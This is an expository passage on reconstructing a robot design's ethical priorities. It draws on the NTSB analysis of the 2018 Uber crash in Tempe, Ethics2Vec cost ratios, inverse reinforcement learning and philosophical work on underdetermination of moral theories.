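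Published diagrams can show what a robot takes into account. Wallace (2019), in *Ethics and inscription in social robot design*, studied the images in 277 papers from four years of a conference on social robotics. In one paper, a photograph shows a therapist, an autistic child and a small humanoid robot. Next to it, a diagram represents the same scene as three ovals, two arrows and an angle labelled β. Wallace argues that such pictures replace an uncertain human situation with geometric certainty. If the software receives only the angle, whether the child is enjoying the session can't affect what the robot does. But the diagram may be a simplification, so an inspector still has to check the code.

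Wallace's method relies on interpretation, which he sometimes takes too far. He compares a photographed elderly woman with her arms raised in front of a cardboard-like prototype to somebody under arrest, though he allows that she might be exercising. He deliberately interpreted the photograph without the text of the paper it came from. His interpretation may tell us something about how the photograph strikes a viewer, but it is not evidence of the priorities in the robot's design.

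### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs. The following timeline is from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

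| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other | Stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stay still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stay still, partly in the car's lane |
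| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. It then withheld braking for one second, under a feature that Uber called action suppression. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. She began to steer at 0.02 seconds, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

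Several earlier choices contributed to this. Some of the reasons for them, and the changes Uber made afterwards, are also on record:

| Choice before the crash | Reason given | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Wait one second before emergency braking | False alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres | No wait |
| Never brake hard just to soften a collision | None reported | Brakes hard even if it can only soften one |
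| No explicit goal of crossing for pedestrians away from crosswalks | None reported | Crossing there is a possible goal |
| Discard past positions when the classification changes | None reported | Keeps past positions |
| Switch off Volvo's own emergency braking | Radars might interfere, and the brakes couldn't rank two commands | Volvo's braking stays on |
| One operator per car instead of two | More test cars, and a tablet had made the second job simpler | Two operators |

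### What the choices imply

The first two choices settle a conflict between braking hard unnecessarily and failing to brake for a person, and together they restricted braking more than a one-second delay alone would have. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software declared an emergency only if avoiding the collision would require braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed (the limit on jerk). After the wait, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within those same limits. But a car that has driven on for another second needs to brake harder, so the second test was bound to fail unless the danger went away by itself. In a real emergency, the software therefore left hard braking to the operator, and it didn't alert her during the wait.

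The design can be read as putting the avoidance of needless hard braking ahead of protecting a person the car was about to hit, but there is evidence against so damning a reading. Hard braking can hurt people too. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's self-driving cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say whether sudden braking caused any of these, but Uber had some reason to worry about it. The investigators also accepted that briefly holding back the brakes may be reasonable in an experimental system where false alarms are expected.

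Uber also counted on the operator to brake. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *q* the probability that the operator fails to deal with a real one, *h* how bad it is to hit a person, and *s* how bad a hard stop is. Braking at once is better when

*p* × *q* × *h* > *s*

If only one alarm in 100 was real and engineers believed that operators would miss one real danger in 100, waiting made sense to them as long as they thought hitting a person was less than 10,000 times as bad as a hard stop. If they believed that operators would miss one in three, that limit fell to 300 times. So the same one-second wait could come from engineers who cared a great deal about pedestrians but trusted operators too much, or from engineers who cared less about pedestrians and knew the operators well.

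Company records help a little here. While the car was moving, the operator in Tempe spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Uber couldn't have known that in advance, but between April 2017 and February 2018 it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, even though it rarely checked the videos. Somebody at Uber therefore had good reason to doubt that operators were always watching. There is no record of whether the engineers who set the one-second wait knew this.

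The limit on jerk, or how quickly braking could increase, may have mattered more than the wait. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software registered the emergency. If it had started braking then, with jerk limited to 5 metres per second cubed, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 miles per hour. With the limit of 20 that Uber adopted later, and the same maximum braking, it would have hit her at a little over 20 miles per hour, which pedestrians survive much more often. The NTSB reports no reason for the original limit of 5. Landuyt used the same figure as the comfort limit for a hospital robot, but Uber had stopped carrying passengers months earlier, so comfort would have been an odd reason to keep it.

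The best evidence of a priority is Uber's change from two operators to one, about five months before the crash. Uber had already used two operators, and it said that switching to one let it put more test cars on the road. The second operator's official job was to take notes on a laptop, so managers may not have realised that they were removing a second person who could watch the road. That affects how much to blame them, but it doesn't change the commitment, because the arrangement put more testing ahead of a safeguard whether or not anyone noticed.

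The rule about crosswalks is easy to misread. Smart Cities Dive reported that the car didn't stop because Uber hadn't programmed it to react to jaywalkers. The NTSB's account is more complicated. The software gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no explicit goal of crossing, but it could still predict that they would cross from how they moved, provided it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified this woman as one, so the rule may not have applied to her at all. (One sentence in the report does blame the missing crosswalk for the classification itself, which is hard to square with its description of the software.)

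The rule is still a commitment, since it gave more protection to people who crossed where planners wanted them to. Uber can't have thought that nobody crossed elsewhere, because it used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to look out for jaywalkers. Uber added the missing goal within nine months of the crash, but that doesn't prove the change would have been easy before it.

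### What was probably just error

The unstable classification looks like an error, because nobody gained anything when the software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a car. Somebody wrote the rule that discarded her past positions, perhaps deliberately, but it is hard to think of a value it served. A useful test is to ask what the designers gained from a choice. Delaying the brakes reduced violent stops for false alarms, and dropping an operator let them run more test cars. A choice that brought nothing anyone wanted is better evidence of a mistake than of a priority. The test isn't foolproof, because a careless rule may have saved an engineer a week of work, which is also a gain.

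Switching off Volvo's emergency braking is harder to classify. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons for turning it off, and both seem real, but the companies solved both problems after the crash, partly by moving Uber's radars to another frequency. If those fixes would have taken a few weeks in 2017, the choice implies that Uber prioritized starting tests early over having a backup to protect pedestrians, but it implies much less if they would have taken years. The NTSB doesn't report how long the work took, so step three can't be completed.

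An accident report also covers only the conflict that ended in an accident. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but the crash investigation reveals almost nothing about how they handled encounters in which a pedestrian jumped back onto the kerb or a cyclist had to wait, because nobody investigates those.

### What recorders and transparency standards would add

Without the logs, investigators would have had to rely on the accounts of the people involved. The operator told them she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed that she hadn't, and her phone records showed that the phone had been streaming a video throughout the trip.

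Investigators would have learned far less from an ordinary car. Volvo's own recorders stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact, mostly about how the car was moving. That data could have shown that the car didn't brake, but not that its software had classified the woman as a bicycle. The detailed logs existed because this was a test car, and the NTSB got them from Uber. A hospital investigating why its robot porter knocked somebody over may find that the robot kept no such logs.

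Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka have argued since 2017 that robots should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. To help with reconstruction, it would have to store more than Uber's published timeline contains, including the probability behind each classification and the plans the software rejected, with their scores. The rejected plans matter most because they are the alternatives that step three requires. If the porter scored an available slower path slightly worse than the one it took, the recorder would show the difference in score and which term of the cost function caused it.

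IEEE 7001, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, sets out testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, with separate levels for users, safety certifiers, accident investigators and other groups. Winfield led the group that wrote it. The standard is voluntary unless a law or customer requires it. A hospital, for example, could demand a particular level in its contract with a manufacturer.

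Submitting a safety self-assessment to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, was also voluntary when Uber was testing in Tempe. The NTSB later recommended that testers be required to submit one, and NHTSA (2020) quoted the recommendation in its reply. Such an assessment would be of limited use for reconstructing a design's ethical commitments unless it listed the settings that determine whose safety takes priority.

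A recorder cannot store the reason a designer chose a setting years before an accident. Uber's settings are mostly unexplained, and the one-second wait is partly explained only because investigators asked about it after a death. The designers could have written down their reason for each setting when they chose it, along with the alternatives they rejected, much as Bendel attached reasons to each branch of his vacuum cleaner's decision tree. That would take an engineer a few minutes per setting.

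## Estimating commitments from a robot's behaviour

A hospital that buys a porter robot may not get its code or the reasons for its settings, but its staff can watch what the robot does. Two methods derive numerical estimates from such observations. Ethics2Vec estimates how bad one kind of error is, by the design's standards, compared with another. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older and much larger field, aims to infer a whole cost function from the choices a robot or person makes.

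### From errors to a cost ratio

Ethics2Vec starts with a choice between two actions, such as braking or driving on. Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, considers a machine that calculates a score from its sensors and acts when the score reaches a threshold. A car of this kind can make two errors. A false alarm is braking for nothing, and a miss is failing to brake for a pedestrian. The buyer doesn't know how bad the designers considered each error, so Bontempi works it out from how often the errors happen. The calculation needs six quantities:

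- *a* and *m*, the costs of a false alarm and of a miss;
- *P*₊ and *P*₋, the shares of cases with and without a pedestrian;
- TPR, the true positive rate, which is the share of pedestrian cases in which the car brakes;
- FPR, the false positive rate, which is the share of the other cases in which it brakes.

The average cost per case is then

(*a* × FPR × *P*₋) + (*m* × (1 − TPR) × *P*₊)

Bontempi assumes that the car's threshold makes this cost as small as possible. If so, raising the threshold very slightly must save as much through fewer false alarms as it costs through more misses, since otherwise another threshold would be better:

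*a* × *P*₋ × (drop in FPR) = *m* × *P*₊ × (drop in TPR)

Rearranging gives the central result:

*a*/*m* = (drop in TPR / drop in FPR) × (*P*₊/*P*₋)

The first factor on the right is the slope of the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. At the bottom left of the curve the threshold is so strict that the car never brakes, and at the top right it is so lax that the car always brakes. The curve is normally steep at the strict end and flat at the lax end, so a steep slope means that the car avoids false alarms even if this means failing to brake for many pedestrians. The second factor is the ratio of cases with a pedestrian to cases without one.

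Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 when no pedestrian is present, N(0,1), and a bell curve with a mean of 2 when one is, N(2,1). Both have a standard deviation of 1. The slope at a threshold *τ* is the height of the second curve divided by the height of the first, which works out as e^(2*τ* − 2). The last two columns show how many times as bad as a false alarm a miss must be for the threshold to be the best one:

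| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Slope | If 1% of cases are pedestrians | If 10% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 1 | 99 | 9 |
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 7.4 | 13 | 1.2 |

For a threshold of 2 and 1% pedestrians, *a*/*m* is 7.4 × 1/99, or about 0.075, so a miss is about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. Among cases that score almost exactly 2, there are about 13 without a pedestrian for every one with a pedestrian. These cases are at the boundary between braking and not braking, so if the car's threshold is right, 13 needless stops must be about as bad as one miss.

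The share of cases that include a pedestrian has to come from the road where people will use the car. On a test track where half the cases include a dummy pedestrian, the same threshold of 2 would imply that a needless stop is seven times as bad as hitting someone.

Bontempi tested the method on 20 simulated agents, each with a different cost ratio and the best threshold for that ratio. A simulated user recorded each agent's inputs, its actions and the correct actions, and estimated the slope by fitting bell curves to the scores. The estimates recovered the true values, which confirms that the algebra works. But because every agent had the best threshold, the experiment couldn't test what happens when someone sets a threshold badly.

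The name Ethics2Vec refers to methods such as Word2Vec, which represent words as points in space so that similar words are close together. Bontempi represents each agent by two coordinates, the rates at which TPR and FPR change as the threshold moves. In the example, their sizes are 0.24 and 0.24 at a threshold of 1, and 0.40 and 0.05 at a threshold of 2. But the distance between two agents can be misleading. If one manufacturer's scores run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 100, two cars that brake in the same cases will have coordinates that differ by a factor of 100. Only the ratio of the coordinates matters, and an observer still has to multiply it by *P*₊/*P*₋.

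### Arizona and Naples

Bontempi imagines a self-driving car that learned to drive over millions of kilometres in the Arizona desert and now drives in the centre of Naples, where there are far more people. In Bontempi's view, an Italian driver who accepts the car's driving style implicitly puts a lower weight on human life than its American designers intended. The worked example gives the same result. If pedestrians make up 1% of cases in the desert and 10% in Naples (both figures are invented), a car with a threshold of 2 treats a miss as 13 times as bad as a false alarm in the desert, but only 1.2 times as bad in Naples.

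The car's ethics may not have changed. A pedestrian has the same 50% chance of being missed in both places, so someone who thinks the car owes each person a certain level of care could say it treats Neapolitans exactly as it treated Arizonans. But the formula uses totals. In Arizona, not braking at a score just under 2 avoided 13 needless stops for each pedestrian missed, and in Naples it avoids about one.

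A design's commitment is the priority it puts into effect. That priority has changed, because the car now gives up far more safety for each needless stop it avoids, even though the software and the designers' opinion of human life have not changed. An inspector who reports such a ratio should therefore always say where it applies.

Doctors have long used the same formula in reverse, first deciding how bad each kind of error is and then calculating the threshold. The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* (2005) gives the example of a disease for which early detection adds half a year of life and a false alarm takes away a tenth as much. If 10% of people have the disease, the best threshold catches 80% of cases and gives false alarms to 17% of healthy people. If 1% have it, the best threshold catches only 42% of cases and gives false alarms to 1% of healthy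 people. Applying the same values to both populations therefore requires different thresholds. Likewise, keeping the ratio at 13 in Naples would mean lowering the car's threshold from 2 to 0.8. The car would then miss 12% of pedestrians instead of 50%, but brake needlessly in 21% of the other cases.

This assumes that the ROC curve is the same in both places. Metz explains in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* (1979) that the curve doesn't depend on how common a disease is, but may depend on the mix of early and advanced cases, since early disease can be harder to detect. Pedestrians who step out from between parked cars are probably harder to detect than people on an open desert road, so an inspector would have to measure the curve again in Naples.

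Bontempi's claim about the Italian driver is also too strong. Accepting a car shows at most that she prefers it to her other options, which may be an older car or no car. She probably can't change the threshold and may never have seen the error rates. A fairer claim is that the threshold would be the best one for her only if she held this view of human life.

### What the observer has to record

An observer who watches a car brake can learn its two error rates at one threshold, which give one point on the ROC curve. The formula uses the curve's slope at that point, which the two rates don't determine. In the example with a threshold of 2, the observer would find 2% false alarms and 50% misses. If the scores for pedestrians had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, both rates would be the same, but the slope would be half as large, and a miss would be 27 times as bad as a false alarm instead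 of 13. Unless the robot keeps a log of its scores, an observer has to guess how spread out they are.

The method can require a lot of data, as a large study of radiologists shows. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) asked 21 Dutch radiologists to score each mammogram for suspicion as well as make their usual decision. Only 315 of the 40,829 readings were of mammograms with cancer. The radiologists flagged 2.26% of readings. The researchers estimated that, per 1,000 readings, flagging 5 more would find 0.14 more cancers, while flagging 5 fewer would miss another 0.27.

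By Bontempi's reasoning, these radiologists act as if missing a cancer is between 18 and 35 times as bad as flagging a healthy woman. They would flag more women if they thought a missed cancer was worse than that, and fewer if they thought it was less bad. This doesn't show that they hold that opinion, because the Dutch programme aims to recall fewer than 2.5% of women, and the ratio may reflect that target more than any radiologist's values.

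### Choosing a speed

Many of a robot's choices, such as its speed, are not between two actions. For these, Bontempi lists the risks that a user cares about and calculates how each would change if the machine acted slightly differently. Driving faster raises the risk of an accident and lowers the risk of arriving late. Let *A* be the change in accident risk per extra kilometre per hour, added up over every moment of the trip. Let *B* be the same sum for the risk of being late, which is negative. If the car's speeds are the best ones for a user who gives the two risks weights of *w*₁ and *w*₂, a slight change of speed must make no difference overall:

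*w*₁ × *A* + *w*₂ × *B* = 0, so *w*₁/*w*₂ = −*B*/*A*

The paper prints the last step, equation 17, incorrectly. The equation divides the two changes at each moment and then adds up the results, but it should total each change first and then divide the totals. Suppose that in each of four identical hours, an extra kilometre per hour raises the accident risk by 0.02 percentage points and lowers the risk of lateness by 0.1 percentage points. The totals are 0.08 and 0.4, so the correct ratio is 0.4/0.08 = 5, which means an accident counts 5 times as much as lateness. The printed formula gives 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20, and more frequent readings would push that figure higher.

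In the simulation, a car has four hours to travel 250 kilometres. Bontempi compares ten rules for setting its speed, from aggressive to cautious, using invented curves for the risk of an accident and the risk of arriving late. Under the most aggressive rules, extra speed adds a lot of accident risk and removes very little risk of lateness, so these rules suit only somebody who minds lateness a great deal. The reverse is true of the cautious rules. The method therefore ranks the ten rules in the order anyone would expect from the speeds alone. Bontempi gives no weights for the rules, so the misprint doesn't affect any reported result.

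Adding up over the whole trip can hide an inconsistency. Suppose the driving in the first hour implies that accidents count twice as much as lateness, and the driving in the second implies that they count half as much. No single pair of weights fits both hours, but the summed formula still gives a ratio between the two. An observer should also calculate the ratio for parts of the trip, taking into account that driving fast early leaves more time later.

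The formula also fails when a machine is at a limit. If the hospital porter always drove at its maximum of 0.4 metres per second, an observer could conclude only that it might have gone faster without the limit.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns to behave in whatever way earns the most reward, as calculated by a formula called the reward function. A reward function is like a cost function with the sign reversed. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward function from the behaviour.

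In the porter's first encounter with the patient, slowing down adds 4 seconds, and passing close means going 0.7 metres into her space. If an observer sees the porter slow down, a metre of her space must be worth more than 5.7 seconds of delay (4/0.7). If the porter passes equally close in another corridor, where slowing down would add 6 seconds, a metre must be worth less than 8.6 seconds (6/0.7). More encounters would narrow the range.

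In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in general terms. The observer knows what each action is likely to lead to, sees what the agent does, and assumes that this behaviour is optimal. The task is to find every reward function that would make it so. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the situation the agent is in, and a reward function qualifies if, in every situation,

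expected value after the observed action ≥ expected value after any other action

The value of a situation is the total reward the agent would collect from there if it kept behaving as observed, with later rewards usually counting for less. Oh gives a proof in a few lines in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The reward for the current situation is the same whichever action the agent takes, so the actions can differ only in what comes next.

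### Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere meets Ng and Russell's condition because it makes every action equally good. A robot that rushed past patients and one that waited for them would both be optimal. Multiplying a reward function by any positive number also leaves the best behaviour unchanged, as doubling both of the porter's weights did.

Other changes look ethically important but make no difference either. Suppose a porter loses 5 points whenever it enters a patient's room and gains 5 whenever it leaves. The points cancel out over each visit, so the porter takes the same routes as it would without the rule. (If the delivery is to the room itself, every possible route loses the same 5 points.) An inspector who found the penalty in the code might still mistake it for a commitment to privacy. Researchers call such additions to a reward function potential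 shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that an observer can't tell from behaviour in a single environment whether a reward function contains them, however much data the observer has.

Ng and Russell dealt with the ambiguity by choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That makes sense for teaching another robot to behave the same way, but an inspector has no reason to think that the designers' own weights maximise this margin. Skalse (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward function must match the demonstrator's intentions if it is meant to reveal what the demonstrator wants, but it needn't if it is only used for imitation.

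An observer can reduce the ambiguity by watching the same robot in other settings. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that observing an agent in sufficiently different environments, or when it gives future rewards a different weight, can help identify its reward. A hospital could therefore test its robot porter in wide and narrow corridors, with urgent and routine deliveries, instead of recording it in the same corridor for a year.

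### What recent work can recover

Much of the recent work assumes that choices are somewhat random, with cheaper options more likely. This is called the maximum-entropy approach. Under the weights from the first corridor example, slowing down cost 4 and passing close cost 3.5. The chance of passing close is then

e^(−3.5) / (e^(−3.5) + e^(−4)) = 62%

An observer who sees a driver pass close in 62 of 100 such encounters can infer a reward difference of about 0.5 between the options. The observer can therefore estimate how much better one option is, as well as which is better. The frequencies also rule out a reward of zero everywhere, which would make all options equally likely.

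*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) applies this approach to a planner much like the porter's. The researchers recorded human drivers, found the candidate path closest to what the driver did at each moment, and looked for the weights that made those paths most probable. They rescaled the terms first, so their weights are easier to compare with one another than the porter's −11.0 and 2.0.

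The fit still depends on what the planner can generate. If a driver backs up to let a patient through but the planner has no reversing paths, the fit would record the nearest candidate, probably stopping, and the data would not show the driver's courtesy. The researchers also required every weight to be zero or more, so a driver who enjoyed getting close to people would seem indifferent to it.

A robot that replans constantly creates a further difficulty, because an observer sees only the first step of each plan. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, worked out what can be recovered in a simple case, with linear movement and costs made up of squared and linear terms. For example, a robot with one control and one measurement might set its speed by its distance from the person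 ahead. Its rule is then a straight line, which two numbers describe. If the cost function has three unknown weights, different sets of weights can produce the same line. Two exact observations at different distances determine the line, but further observations cannot show which set of weights produced it.

The same result implies that any weights matching the two observations also predict the robot's speed at every other distance, even if the weights are wrong. A hospital that only wants to know what its porter will do next may therefore not need the true cost function. The porter's cost function is too complicated for the theorem to apply directly, but it is unlikely to be easier to recover.

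*Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) identifies another source of ambiguity. When a system has fewer controls than variables describing its state, different cost weights can produce the same motion. This is often true of wheeled robots, which control only their speed and turning rate but have a state that includes both position and direction.

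Researchers can get a single answer by making stronger assumptions. *SocialTraj* (2025) describes a system that predicts vehicles' movements. It represents each driver's attitude to other people as one angle, called social value orientation, and estimates the angle from the path the vehicle took. One number is much easier to estimate than a whole reward function. However, the method assigns an angle to every driver, even one who left a large gap only because he was distracted by his phone.

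Measurement errors can also distort the estimated weights. Some methods find the weights that come closest to meeting the condition that a slight change must make no difference, a condition Bontempi applies to speed. In *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2025) warn that very little noise can make a common method of this kind return completely different weights. A more robust approach is to calculate the best movement for each possible set of weights and compare it with the measured one. This is slow, but their version cut the computing time by a factor of 15 on a simulated arm with two joints. Their version leaves out limits on movement because people rarely move at their limits, but robots often do.

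### What all the methods assume

Ethics2Vec and inverse reinforcement learning usually depend on the same three assumptions, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it seems.

Methods that infer a reward function from a robot's behaviour assume that the design is optimal for something. In one sense this is always true, because any behaviour is optimal under a reward function that gives a point for behaving in exactly that way. The assumption becomes informative only when the observer limits which reward functions to consider, and then it can be false. When Winfield's robot hesitated between two proxy humans and saved neither, an observer who assumed that it was optimal would have had to conclude that it gave little weight to saving them. An observer often can't tell from behaviour alone whether a robot's failure reflects its values or a lack of competence.

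Some researchers have dropped this assumption, but they have to replace it with another. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) accepts imperfect demonstrators, so a constant reward still fits the data. The researchers choose among the rewards that fit by comparing the demonstrators' behaviour with behaviour they know or assume to be much worse. A hospital could do this for its porter only if it had already decided what counts as bad behaviour towards patients.

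Optimality is a safer assumption for many robots than for people. A planner like the porter's chooses the candidate path with the lowest cost, but an inspector could read its weights directly if the manufacturer allowed it. A robot that runs on a trained model may have no such weights, so an inspector has more need to estimate its priorities from behaviour, but less reason to think that it is minimising any particular cost.

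The methods also depend on the observer having listed the right criteria. Suppose a porter slows down in crowded corridors because its camera software needs longer to process a busy scene. An observer who has listed only delay and patients' space will conclude that the porter gives great weight to patients' space. Nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. Bontempi accepts that the designers' criteria may differ from the user's, and aims to express the machine's behaviour in terms of the user's. This is reasonable as long as nobody reads the result as a description of what the designers wanted.

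Finally, the methods assume that the criteria can be summed, so a large enough gain on one makes up for a loss on another. Many designers don't make such trade-offs. An engineer might set the braking threshold at 2 only because customers tolerate false alarms in no more than 2.3% of cases. Ethics2Vec would estimate that this engineer considers a miss 13 times as bad as a false alarm in the desert and 1.2 times as bad in Naples, though the engineer never compared the two. The Dutch target for recalls is a similar cap.

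Some newer methods estimate limits as well as weights. *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (2025) covers how decisions can reveal which options were off limits, and *DRIVE* (2025) describes a system that learns from recordings of real traffic which constraints human drivers seem to follow. Because priorities may also change from one moment to the next, *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the weights vary during a single arm movement. These methods fit a wider range of designs, but their added flexibility also allows more explanations of the same behaviour.

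An observer can test the assumptions together by fitting the weights to half of the recorded encounters and using them to predict the rest. Poor predictions mean at least one assumption is wrong or there is too little data. Good predictions are useful to a hospital but don't prove the weights are right, since the wrong weights can predict just as well. Even ethical theories based on different reasons may require the same act in every case.

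## Why the same evidence fits more than one ethics

Suppose an observer has recorded a hospital porter robot for a year and can predict its every move. The robot always gives way to patients. The record fits a design that treats frightening a patient as a serious harm, and it equally fits one that gives patients a right of way no delivery can override. It also fits a design that aims only for speed but plans so badly that the robot keeps stopping. If the robot runs on a language model, the model may have produced a noble reason each time, regardless of why the robot gave way.

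### Same verdicts, different reasons

In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) define a moral theory's "deontic content" as its verdicts, for each situation, on which acts are permissible. They write *R*(*K*) for the set of acts the theory permits in situation *K*. If the porter can slow down, pass close or freeze, and the theory permits only slowing down, then *R*(*K*) = {slow down}.

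An ethical theory also explains its verdicts. Dietrich and List represent the explanation by which properties of an option matter and which sets of properties outweigh others. Different explanations can produce the same verdicts, or deontic content. If a robot passing close to patients always frightens them and always infringes their right of way, a theory based on fright and a theory based on rights will give the same verdicts about passing close. Dietrich and List compare this to the philosopher W. V. Quine's point that rival scientific theories can fit all the same observations.

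The difference between two explanations with exactly the same deontic content matters less for a robot's design than for moral philosophy. A design's commitments are the priorities it puts into effect, so both explanations describe the same commitments. The reasons matter when something they depend on changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes two theories that both require people to maximise pleasure, one because the results are best and the other because God wills it. They would require different things if God willed something else. Similarly, one porter robot might give way because its software counts fright as a harm, and another because it looks up the hospital's right-of-way policy. They would behave identically until somebody edited the policy. Their deontic content would have differed all along, but nobody could detect the difference from a year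 of ordinary deliveries.

### Restating theories as consequentialist

Some philosophers believe they can restate every plausible moral theory as a form of consequentialism. The philosopher James Dreier's method is to count whatever is wrong under a theory as a bad result. If breaking promises is wrong, an outcome ranks lower when it includes a broken promise, and if breaking them is absolutely wrong, the broken promise gets a negative weight that no amount of other good can outweigh.

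Engineers do much the same when they turn a prohibition into a cost because their planner only accepts costs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Seth Lazar restates his duty-based theory in consequentialist form for a similarly practical reason, to apply decision theory to uncertain cases, and this doesn't make him a consequentialist. One can also go in the other direction and restate utilitarianism as a theory about respect for humanity, by assuming that an act shows respect exactly when it maximises pleasure.

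Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that the recipe has limits. On his definition, a theory is consequentialist if exactly one ranking of outcomes gives all its verdicts, so that in every situation the permitted acts are those with the highest-ranked outcome available. He proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: any two agents who face the same possible outcomes have the same permissions. A rule that a robot must never injure anyone itself, even to stop two other robots from each injuring someone, violates this.
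- No moral dilemmas: every situation has at least one permitted act. Two absolute prohibitions violate this if a robot can get into a position where every option breaks one of them.
- Dominance: if *x* is permitted and *y* is forbidden in one situation, *y* is forbidden in every situation where *x* is available.

Brown's main example of a theory that violates dominance permits any act that produces at least 80% of the best available total well-being. A porter could follow a similar rule by taking the fastest path that scores at least 80% of the best available score for the patient's comfort. Suppose three paths score 120, 100 and 80, and the less comfortable paths are faster. The cut-off is 96, so the porter takes the path scoring 100. If a trolley then blocks the path scoring 120, the cut-off falls to 80 and the porter switches to the path scoring 80. Blocking a path the porter wasn't going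 to take has changed its choice between the other two.

An observer can test the assumption that a robot ranks paths in a fixed order by removing an option it didn't choose. If this changes what the robot does, no fixed ranking explains its behaviour, and weights estimated on that assumption will be misleading.

A defender of the recipe could include the alternatives in the description of each outcome, so that "taking the path scoring 80 when 120 was available" is a different outcome from taking it when 120 was not. Some ranking will then always fit. But Dietrich and List point out that if every outcome can occur in only one situation, the ranking only restates the theory's verdicts. On moral dilemmas, Dreier replies that theories containing them are implausible, and Martin Peterson proposes a circular ranking in which every option is worse than some other. This dispute is easier to handle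 for robots, because a machine whose rules forbid every option still does something, even if it only stands still. The designers' choice of that behavior is one of the design's commitments.

### Values and competence

A robot may treat patients badly because its design puts them last or because it plans badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem for people, whose behaviour reflects both what they want and how well they pursue it. They describe an agent by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour *π*:

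*p*(*R*) = *π*

The planner turns an agent's reward function into behaviour, and it includes all of the agent's biases and limitations. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the agent's behaviour in every situation, which is far more than any hospital could record. Even so, for any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour. If the agent is known to plan perfectly, observing it in varied settings can reduce the remaining ambiguity about its reward. But varied settings can't resolve the ambiguity that arises when the planner is also unknown.

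The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward function and the planner. For a porter that hurries past patients, the possible explanations include these:

| What the reward function favours | How the porter plans |
|---|---|
| Speed over patients' space | Well, with some flaws |
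| Nothing | Follows a fixed list of responses |
| Doing exactly what the porter does | Perfectly |
| Patients' space over speed | Picks what its reward function ranks worst, with the same flaws |

The second and third explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour, so they are about as short as any explanation can be. The last explanation is the first with the sign of the reward function reversed and the planner reversed to match, so those two are about equally long. Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to prefer one over the other, although they attribute opposite values to the porter.

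Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the empty ones. One reason they give is that a full account of a person's biases must include how strong each one is, and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Another is that thinkers have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without success. These points suggest that the reasonable explanation is complicated, but it could still be the shortest program that produces the behaviour. This is quite likely for a robot that contains a cost function and a search routine, because its real program may be shorter than a list of everything it does.

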